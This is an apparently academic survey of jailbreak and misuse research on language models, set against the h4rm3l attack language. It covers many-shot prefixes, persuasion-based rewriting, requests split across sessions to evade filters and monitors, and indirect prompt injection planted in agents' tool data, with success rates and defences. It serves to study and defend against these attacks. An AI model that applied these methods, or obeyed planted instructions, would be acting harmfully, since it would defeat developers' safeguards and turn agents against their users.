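At a given prompt length, the number of examples made little difference. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did a single example repeated many times. Even meaningless filler text worked. A model cannot learn to answer harmful questions from filler, so imitation does not explain that result. Perhaps long prompts weaken safety behaviour. These prompts opened with an instruction, which the original attack lacks, so it is hard to apply the result to that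 attack. When the instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length.

### A constant prefix

The examples can stay the same for every request and every target. If e is the text containing all of them, the attack is

f(x) = ex

which means e followed by the request x. No attack fits the definition of a string function more easily. h4rm3l's RoleplayingDecorator, which puts any chosen text around a request, can express it in one step. The attack has the right type and needs no information from the target, so the only remaining sense in which the language might "lack" it is that a search would be unlikely to find it.

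The longest prompts Anil and colleagues used on these harmful requests had nearly 70,000 tokens. h4rm3l's search shows a language model 15 example programs at a time, so 15 programs with prefixes of that length would take up about a million tokens. The model would then have to write new prefixes, which a safety-trained model might refuse to do. A primitive that takes n examples from a file would solve both problems, and the search would only have to adjust n.

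Such a primitive says nothing about which examples the file should contain, and the choice can decide whether the attack works. When the final request concerned deception, Anil and colleagues found that examples about discrimination alone failed. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples from deception itself. (Kim and colleagues found little effect of topic, possibly because they took their examples from public collections that the models had already seen.)

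*PANDAS* (2025) adds adaptive sampling of examples, along with other changes to the prompt. In tests by Chen and colleagues on AdvBench requests, it raised success on Llama 3.1 8B from 74.8% to 96.0% but made almost no difference on GPT-4o. A string function can pick examples to suit the topic of the request, but picking them by watching which ones work on the target requires a search like PAIR's.

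### Length limits

Σ* contains texts of every length, but a real tool or service may accept only L tokens. If the request takes up |x| tokens and each example takes up ℓ, the number of examples can be at most

n ≤ (L − |x|)/ℓ

If the 70,000-token prompts had 205 examples, each example took about 340 tokens. Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens would hold about 12 of them, and in the tests on Claude 2.0, prompts with 16 examples succeeded at most 6% of the time. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 375 examples. Claude Opus 4.6 offers a window of a million tokens in beta, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, and that would hold about 2,900.

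A language whose programs can output at most 4,096 tokens therefore cannot express the 205-example attack, whatever primitives it has. Anthropic calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but this would also stop other users from submitting long inputs.

A length limit on each message is weaker than one on the whole conversation, because an attacker could spread the examples over a fixed sequence of messages and deliver more text than any single string could. However, the target would reply after each message, and any refusals would become part of the transcript.

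### Examples without role markers

Anil and colleagues note that the standard attack requires an API, the interface that developers' software uses, because applications such as ChatGPT don't let users insert invented dialogue into the chat history. An ordinary user can still type the dialogue as plain text with made-up labels.

How much the attack weakens without the real role labels depends on the target model. Translating the labels or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" changed the intercept for Claude 2.0 but not the slope, and seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. Even with "banana" and "orange" as labels, the model's internal representation of each label came to resemble that of the real role over the course of the conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, made-up labels stopped almost all the harmful answers, though not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect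 that this small model couldn't interpret unfamiliar labels, in which case stripping the markers would protect a more capable model less.

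## Persuasion that depends on meaning

A prefix of examples can stay the same whatever the request says, and a cipher ignores the meaning of the request too. Shifting every letter three places down the alphabet turns "water the basil today" into "zdwhu wkh edvlo wrgdb", and the rule works just as well on nonsense. It also works on fragments. If c is the cipher and xy means the text x followed by the text y, then

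c(xy) = c(x)c(y)

so a program can encode a request one letter at a time without knowing what comes next.

Persuasion usually has to fit the request. To make the same sentence persuasive, a writer might add that basil wilts quickly in dry soil and that a little water now would save the plant. That argument is useless for "prune the roses" and would backfire for "leave the cactus dry". The writer has to read the whole sentence and know something about plants.

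A string function can still express this kind of persuasion, because it may pair each request with whatever argument suits it. A single persuasive message can be written without seeing the target's replies. However, it is difficult to write a rule that produces a suitable argument for every request.

### Forty techniques and a rewriting model

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, trained a language model to do the rewriting. They began with a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, including logical appeals, expert endorsement, compliments, time pressure and threats. Each technique has a definition and an example in which someone uses it to persuade a smoker to quit.

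Ordinary models often refused to paraphrase harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues found a prompt that got GPT-4 to paraphrase one such request, and they collected three versions for each persuasion technique. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these 120 examples, and the resulting model could rewrite other requests too. It takes a request and the name of a technique, and its messages follow no fixed template.

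The first experiment used 42 requests in 14 categories, with 20 rewritings of each request per technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. The target, GPT-3.5, blocked all the original requests. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories. The best technique depended on the topic. Logical appeals worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, and the reverse was true of appeals to negative emotions.

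In the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a new version of the rewriting model on 230 successful prompts and used it on 50 AdvBench requests. In each trial, they tried the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until the judge found a success. The table compares the results after three trials with those of PAIR, using a similar number of prompts.

| Target | Persuasion | PAIR |
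|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% |

With ten trials, persuasion succeeded on 92% to 94% of the requests on the first three models. But even three trials can mean 120 prompts per request. By the same rough calculation as for Huang's random chains, a success rate below 2% per prompt would be enough to reach 88%, so we can't infer much from these figures about how well a single rewriting works. The judge's verdicts affected when the attempts stopped but not the wording of later messages, so each message is still the output of a string function.

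These results are now mainly of historical interest. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested five of the techniques and found that they consistently did poorly against strong guardrails.

### Classic principles of persuasion

Some persuasion needs little tailoring. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion that psychologists have long studied in people. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. In the authority prompt, for example, the user says that a famous AI developer promised the model would help. In the control, the promise comes from someone who knows nothing about AI.

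The experiment included 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and prompt type. The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion did not raise compliance in 22 of 49 combinations of principle and request, because the model always complied with the control or never complied at all. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

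*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The researchers asked how to make six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every combination of model and persuasion principle, although the models sometimes noticed the tactic in their reasoning and remarked that the user was flattering them.

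The table gives compliance with the control prompt, then with the persuasive one.

| Principle | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
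| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

The control figures vary so much because the control prompts have effects of their own. In the published examples, the control for commitment is the request alone, and GPT-4o mini answered the lidocaine question in that form 0.7% of the time. The control for liking adds a supposedly neutral introduction that praises humans in general and asks for a favour, and with it the model answered 99.9% of the time.

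In the 2026 experiment, the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity got more compliance than their own controls, which is good evidence that these principles influence models. But an attacker would have done better with the plain question, which got 47% compliance, than with any of those four prompts.

Most of the prompts put fixed text around the request, with small changes to suit the topic, so h4rm3l can express them with its template primitive. But commitment takes two messages, with the target's answer between them. The user first asks for something related but easier, such as a milder insult, and makes the real request after the target has complied.

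Commitment raised compliance by 36 points in 2026, compared with an average of about 12 for the other six principles. Commitment uses two messages, while the published examples of the other principles use one. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the size of each effect depends heavily on the wording. They didn't test the two commitment messages merged into one, so nobody knows how much of the effect a string function could reproduce.

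### What each language allows

Every step in Huang's string compositions must be deterministic and reversible. Adding fixed text around a request meets both conditions, since a program can undo it by removing the added text. None of the 20 published transformations wraps a request in fixed persuasive text, but the rules would allow one that did.

Rewriting a request as a persuasive message tailored to it does not meet the conditions. "Water the basil today" and "the basil needs watering today" might both lead to the same message, and then no function could recover the original wording. The rewriting model may also write something different each time. A researcher can prevent this by making the model always choose the most probable token, but the rewriting would still have no exact inverse.

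A transformation can depend on meaning and still be treated as reversible. Huang's example of a chain starts by translating the text into German and treats that step as reversible, although a sentence translated into German and back often returns with different words. Huang requires inverses so that a program can decode the target's replies. Replies to a persuasive message normally need no decoding, so the method would lose little by dropping this requirement for persuasion.

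h4rm3l already allows persuasive rewriting, because its primitives can call a helper model. Doumbouya and colleagues name it among the attacks the language can represent and provide two primitives for it. One applies a technique from Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy, with logical appeal as the default, and the other simply asks the helper to make the request persuasive. One of their starting examples combines the second primitive with rarer synonyms and two role-play instructions. It succeeded on 18% of requests with Llama 3 70B and on none with Claude 3 Sonnet, where Anthropic's extra filters were active.

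### Naming an attack without explaining it

One could object that h4rm3l only names this attack and leaves the helper model to write the persuasive text. A reader can work out exactly what text the target will get from a program with a Base64 primitive, but not from one that calls for a persuasive rewriting, because the knowledge of how to persuade is in the helper's weights.

The usual reply is that a language expresses a function extensionally if one of its programs gives the same outputs for the same inputs, however it computes them. A helper model with fixed weights and a fixed source of randomness is a string function. In principle, someone could copy the whole model into h4rm3l's generic Python primitive instead of calling it. The program would then contain billions of numbers, and reading it would not help anyone understand the attack better.

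This is a good defence of the claim that h4rm3l includes all string transformations, which doesn't require the language to explain them. But Doumbouya and colleagues also present the language as a way to make research on model behaviour interpretable and reproducible. The objection succeeds against that claim wherever a transformation's effect depends mainly on what a helper does. If a search finds that persuasive rewriting works on some target, developers can see from the program which primitive to worry about, but they have to read the messages to find out which arguments worked.

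### Repeating and comparing the results

Unlike h4rm3l's primitives for inserting random characters, the persuasion primitives take no seed, so the same program may produce a different message each time. If the helper is a commercial model, its owner may also update or withdraw it. Researchers can save the messages and resend them, but can't reuse them for new requests.

Two attacks with the same name can also differ. Zeng and colleagues withheld their rewriting model to prevent misuse, so h4rm3l's version gives their definitions and examples to a general-purpose helper model. If the h4rm3l version does worse against a target, the target may be more resistant or the helper may be less persuasive. The helper might also refuse to rewrite a harmful request, as ordinary models often did for Zeng and colleagues, and the target could then receive the refusal as its prompt. Sending the same saved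 messages to every target avoids these problems when comparing targets. Measuring the technique itself would require testing it with several helpers.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rewritten request still asks for the same thing. For example, a rewrite might turn "Water the basil today" into a moving message about thirsty plants that ends by asking why basil needs water. The target would answer the question without watering the basil. A careful judge would compare the reply with the original request and record a failure, while a lenient one might record a success. Neither verdict would show whether the target can be persuaded to water the basil.

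One of Zeng and colleagues' defences provides a rough check of how much the attack relies on persuasion. They trained a summariser to remove the persuasion and recover the core request, then gave the target model only the summary. On GPT-4, this cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 2%. Paraphrasing the message, which left most of the persuasion in place, cut it only to 60%. The summariser also lowered GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 8.97 to 6.65, probably because it removed useful details from ordinary requests.

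If f is the rewriting and S is the summariser, one could replace Huang's exact inverse with the requirement that S(f(x)) mean the same as x. This check is unreliable because the summariser learned from pairs of persuasive messages and harmful requests, so it may put back something the rewriting left out. In one published example, the persuasive message asks for a high-level description of the chemistry behind a type of weapon, while the summary asks how to make the weapon. GPT-4 answered the message and refused the summary, but the summary is also a more harmful request.

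Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of their rewritings and found that 92.9% used the intended technique, but a rewriting can use the right technique and still be a milder request than the original.

### One message or an argument

Zeng and colleagues limited their study to single messages, though they note that persuasion often takes several exchanges. They left open whether a target that had already refused would become easier or harder to persuade.

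In more recent work, the attacker is a model that argues with its target. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one leading model played a user who wanted an argumentative essay. In five-turn conversations, it persuaded other leading models, and a second copy of itself, to write essays they refused to write when asked directly, such as defences of a flat Earth or denials of climate change. The attacker came up with some of its arguments without being told to use them. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers in conversations with nine widely used models, and concludes that such attackers make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts.

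A conversation gives the attacker more attempts as well as replies to read, so these successes don't show how much it helped to answer the target's objections. Some of the arguments didn't depend on the target's replies. Nogueira and colleagues describe the argument that other AI systems accept the request, which a string function could put in the first message. Another argument is that refusing is a form of gatekeeping, which an attacker can also make in advance if a refusal seems likely. Answering the particular reason a target gives for refusing requires an attack policy, even if a helper model writes the answer.

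## Requests split across separate conversations

An attacker can also avoid refusals by splitting a harmful task across separate conversations, so that no single conversation contains the whole task. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call these requests mosaic prompts in *LLM Censorship*. The paper treats them separately from another weakness of filters, that a target can encode its reply. A string-transformation language can express attacks that use encoded replies, but not mosaic prompts.

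### A filter that cannot read the code

An output filter passes on any reply in a set P of permitted texts and replaces every other reply with a refusal. Glukhov and colleagues prove a theorem about filters that classify replies by meaning. Such a filter should treat an encrypted copy of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decrypt it. The theorem also assumes that the target follows instructions well enough to apply any invertible transformation g to its own reply.

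If the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows, it must then permit everything or nothing. The published proof pairs off whole groups of texts, but one pair is enough to show the idea:

1. Suppose the filter permits some texts, such as "the fern is green", and forbids others, such as "water the basil".
2. Let g swap these two texts and leave all others alone. Applying g twice restores the original, so g is invertible.
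3. A target that wants to write "water the basil" and applies g will write "the fern is green".
4. The filter receives only "the fern is green", which could be an ordinary remark or the forbidden text in code. Since the user may know g, the filter must forbid it.
5. This contradicts the first step, and the same argument works for any other permitted text.

The theorem's standard is very strict, since a reply is forbidden if any code the user might know would make it harmful. The theorem also covers only filters that look at the reply alone. The user has to tell the target about the code, and a filter on incoming messages could look for those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept this limit, though they argue that no general method can predict what a set of programmed instructions will do.

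Huang's string compositions already use this weakness whenever they tell the target to encode its reply.

### Parts that need no disguise

In a mosaic attack, the forbidden text w is a combination of permitted parts:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

S is the structure that joins the parts. The attacker gets each part from a separate conversation and applies S without the target's help.

Suppose a gardening assistant refuses to write a watering plan for the basil. A user opens three new conversations and asks one question in each:

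- How much water does a small potted herb need on a warm day? (A glass.)
- What is the best time of day to water pots? (Early morning.)
- How can I tell if the soil is dry? (Push a finger into it.)

The user then writes, "Every morning, push a finger into the basil's soil, and if it is dry, pour in a glass of water." The user never sends the assistant the word "basil", and the questions contain no cipher, role-play or persuasion. Other gardeners ask the same questions, so a better filter for single messages would not solve the problem.

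Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws against robots harming people. Several robots each carry out a step that seems innocent, and together they poison someone.

An attacker can also combine mosaic prompts with coded replies. If a filter permits only the replies "yes" and "no", the attacker could use a separate conversation to ask whether each binary digit of the forbidden answer is a 1. At eight digits per character, an answer of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. These questions would look suspicious, though, and the target would have to use exactly the same answer in every conversation.

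The attacker also has to know S and which parts to ask for. An attacker can get every letter of the alphabet from any model, but can't arrange the letters into a secret without already knowing it.

### A last step outside the target

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, divide the attack into three steps. A decomposer D turns the request x into parts, the target T answers each part, and a composer C combines the answers:

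D(x) = (x₁, …, xₙ)  
yᵢ = T(xᵢ)  
y = C(y₁, …, yₙ)

Like a program for a fixed sequence, D returns a list of texts, but each xᵢ starts a new transcript, while the messages of a fixed sequence all go into one. C takes several replies and returns one text. It runs after the target has finished, whereas a h4rm3l program finishes before the target starts.

Someone could write a separate h4rm3l program for each part. The programs would produce the right messages, but h4rm3l's formula would compare each reply with the original request. A reply about testing soil is not a watering plan for the basil, so the judge would return 0 every time, and the measured success rate would be zero even if the attack always worked.

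A primitive with its own connection to the target could send all three questions and join the answers. The program would then have the finished plan before sending its official message, making that message unnecessary.

Putting all the parts into one message would turn the attack back into a string function. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much this weakens the attack, using nine recent models and two harmful tasks divided into parts. The attack succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the parts in one prompt, 26% with the parts spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with a new session for each part. The gap between one prompt and separate sessions is much larger than the three points Gibbs and colleagues gained by splitting a text within one conversation.

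Splitting did not help against every model, and two tasks are too few to establish a general rate. An attempt also needed only half the points on a checklist of the finished product's components to count as a success. The attacker model may also have had more chances in the separate sessions, because it continued each one until that session's part was complete.

### Measuring what the answers reveal

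If every reply is acceptable by itself, counting harmful replies won't detect the attack. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measured how much the replies improved an attacker model's answer to a forbidden question. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker model gives to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

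p₁ log(p₁/p₀)

The factor p₁ in front gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores only 0.02.

Glukhov and colleagues' attacker model wrote sub-questions, extracted the useful part of each reply and added it to its notes. It could use the notes to write further sub-questions, so the attack can adapt even though every conversation is new. The forbidden questions were multiple-choice items on biology and chemistry from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers kept only items that the filter model Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and they used the same filter on the target's inputs and outputs.

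| Attacker model | Attack | Leak, biology | Leak, chemistry | Filter flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Sub-questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Sub-questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Sub-questions leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. They also set off the filter less often. However, WMDP questions are a weak test of whether leading models refuse. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them when asked directly.

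The 2024 paper also shows why stopping this kind of leak makes a model less useful to honest users. One proposed defence returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. Suppose one answer can leak up to 0.5, and the provider wants ten independent answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. Each answer may then leak 0.05 on average, so t must be 0.1. Honest users would also get empty replies to about nine out of ten questions that the defence covers.

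### A strong model and a weak one

The attacker can give the joining step to a second model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complies but lacks skill. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless work to the strong model and the easy, harmful work to the weak one. The attack policy chooses each prompt, and the model that receives it, using the record so far, which covers several models and conversations.

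One experiment used 300 requests for code with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none and Llama 2 70B on 2%. When Claude wrote sound code and Llama then added the flaw, 42.7% succeeded, as judged by GPT-4. Splitting the task without combining models helped little. Llama reached 3.3% when it did both steps, and Claude stayed at zero. Other pairs gained less from combining. Mixtral, another open model, rose from 25.3% alone to 31.3% with Claude's help.

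To find questions that weak models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse, Brown and colleagues generated thousands of candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. After extra training on splitting harmless questions, the weak model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers. Each attack could make up to 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table gives the share of correct answers. Its third column shows the result for the best of four jailbreaks, which included PAIR and Crescendo.

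| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. But refusals count as wrong answers here, and guessing among four options would score about 25%. GPT-5's help therefore raised an attacker's score by about 25 points over guessing, rather than by the 49-point difference between the first and last columns.

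The benefit also depends on how weak the attacker's own model is. In a further test, the open model Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions alone, 73% with GPT-5's help, and 85% with Gemini 2.5's help.

### Whether this counts as a jailbreak

One objection is that the basil example involves no jailbreak, since the assistant answered three ordinary questions as its developers intended. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a jailbreak has to produce an on-topic answer to the forbidden prompt, and none of the three replies does. Jones and colleagues also distinguish this risk from jailbreaking, and add that it would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the strong model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise separates decomposition from direct harm, in which a single message fulfils a harmful intent.

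The reply is that someone who obtains a dangerous answer in six pieces can do as much damage as someone who obtains it whole.

Both points are correct. Mosaic prompts count against Doumbouya and colleagues' claim that h4rm3l includes all black-box attacks, if "black-box" describes the attacker's access. They are not evidence that refusal training has failed, so they don't belong in a table of jailbreak success rates.

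An attacker may combine splitting with an ordinary jailbreak, because the target can refuse some of the parts. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), three filter models labelled about 97% of the parts of 253 harmful tasks as benign, but GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions in Brown and colleagues' test. Brown and colleagues found that using an ordinary jailbreak on the refused parts raised the success rate on a small open model.

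### Keeping a record of each user

A detector that reads one whole conversation still receives only one part of a mosaic attack. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts made from two kinds of questions, those that models refused and those that models normally answer. They measured how well it separated the two using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on sub-questions. Training on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

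They then tried judging users instead of prompts. A simple version checks each user's latest messages, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of range by asking many harmless questions. Their improved version stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts across all sessions and gives them to a second model. With Llama 3 70B as that model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But at a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the flags were correct.

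Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records which components of an attack each user has obtained. Experts first list the components of known kinds of attack. After each session, a model adds any components that the assistant's replies supplied to the user's permanent record. Magnet flags a user who has collected enough components of any one attack. It found 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately found 44.6%. The two detectors' flags were about equally accurate. Magnet can only recognise attacks whose components someone has listed, and it assumes that the attacker uses a single account.

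Real attackers may use many sessions and accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. The paper's monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching similarly for related queries before a classifier judges a new one.

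Grouping by similarity cannot show who will combine the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations that look identical to the service. Suppose three accounts ask the three gardening questions. They may belong to three gardeners, or to one person assembling the forbidden plan. If the messages, accounts and times are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must make the same decisions in both, so it will either let the plan through or turn away an honest gardener.

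The service can do better if honest users keep their accounts for a long time, because it can then be stricter with new ones. Sun and colleagues find that this advantage disappears when attackers can keep retrying under new identities and learn from each block. Among other remedies, they suggest linking accounts to people more reliably and making new identities harder to obtain.

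## Attacks that reach an agent through its tools and memory

The attackers described so far all send messages to the target, but an attacker can also leave text where the target will find it. This works on agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that edits files. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and gives its settings, such as which email to open. The software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or replies to the user.

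Tool results often contain text written by strangers. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that exploit this. The attacker plants instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Greshake and colleagues found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, followed instructions hidden on that page. The instructions can also arrive in an email or in code from a public repository, or the user may copy them from the attacker's website and paste them into a chatbot.

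Suppose a gardener asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message from a stranger reads "water the basil today". The assistant should mention the sentence in its summary, and the injection has worked if it turns on the tap instead.

### The user as the victim

In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the developer has trained the model to refuse, whereas in an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party who wants something the user doesn't.

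The planted request is often one that the user could reasonably have made. In one *AgentDojo* test case (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, which some travellers choose to do. Refusal training teaches a model which tasks to turn down, but here the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. Wei and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak starts from a prompt that asks for forbidden behaviour, so it doesn't cover this case.

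A cipher or role-play that hides a harmful topic may therefore not help the attacker much. It could still help if a filter scans tool results for instructions, or if the planted request itself looks dangerous. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing the user's authentication code to someone else.

### Success in the environment

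h4rm3l's formula gives the judge the target's reply and the original request. In the garden example, the reply is a summary of the day's email, so the judge would return 0 whether or not the tap was running.

AgentDojo, a test suite that researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published in 2024, checks what the agent did. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each simulation's state holds all the emails, calendar entries, payments and other data that the agent's tools can read or change. The attacker can control some of this data, such as the body of an incoming email. The suite has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

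For each goal, a short program compares the state before and after the agent's work, for example to check whether a certain email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Let g be the attacker's goal, a(g) the text that the attacker writes for it, ℓ the place where the text goes, and u the user's task. The success rate becomes

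s = s₀ with the text a(g) at place ℓ  
(r, s′) = Agent(u, s)  
ASR(a) = E[H(g, r, s, s′)]

Here s₀ is the original state of the environment, s is the state the agent starts from, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and r is its reply. E averages over the test cases and randomness. In the garden example, H returns 1 because the tap is off in s and on in s′.

The formula keeps the reply r because some injections aim only to change the reply. A hotel listing might contain text that makes the agent recommend that hotel, without changing anything in the user's accounts. Some tests also use the record of tool calls, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did when it ran 13 models on AgentDojo. That record can reveal harm that doesn't show in the final state, such as sending data to an outside website. AgentDojo has grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks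 in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at more than 900 combinations of task and goal.

An attacker may also want the reply to look innocent. Users mostly read the agent's final message, since the log of its tool calls can be too long to check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two judges in most of its 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model confirmed that the reply concealed it.

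This requirement nearly halved the measured success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. A judge that looked for harm only in the reply would have missed the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues counted as successes.

### What the text alone does not settle

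A string function can produce a(g), but the rest of the formula depends on who appears to have written the text, where the text is placed, when the agent reads it, what the agent is allowed to do, and what it remembers afterwards.

Whether text such as "water the basil today" is an instruction or only information depends on who wrote it, so many injections claim a false author. AgentDojo's most effective template is written as a note from the user to the model. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 45.8% of the time without names and 47.7% with the right names for both user and model. A wrong name for either one cut the rate to about 23%. A string function that receives only the goal has no access to these names, so its output must either omit them or rely on guesses.

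*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They got agents to take prohibited actions 4.2% of the time on average when they wrote as the user, and 36.8% of the time when they planted text in third-party data. The gap suggests that an attack's route can matter a lot, but the texts and goals also differed, so the route may not explain all of it.

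Within a single tool result, injections near the end worked best on GPT-4o, with average success of up to 70%. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, where the attacker controls a large share of what the tools return, the success rate was 92%.

The agent also has to read the text. AgentDojo places injections only in data that the user's task requires, so its success rates don't account for injections that the agent never reads. A real attacker can't be sure that an agent will read the injection, but can send the same email to many people. If a tenth of the recipients have an agent that opens the email, and the injection works on 1% of those agents, then 1,000 emails will compromise one agent on average.

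Permissions can stop an attack even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward anyone's messages. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and can use only those. On GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, from either 47.7% or 57.7% without a defence (the paper gives both figures). The defence can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the test cases.

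### How far a string function still gets

A string-transformation language can still produce the injected text. Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers can encode injections to get them past filters, and h4rm3l has primitives for that. Its template primitive can wrap any goal in fixed wording, which greatly affects the success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four templates on GPT-4o. Three succeeded between 3.7% and 5.7% of the time, while the false note from the user succeeded 57.7% of the time.

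Some injections also work in many settings with hardly any changes. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that presented the situation as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

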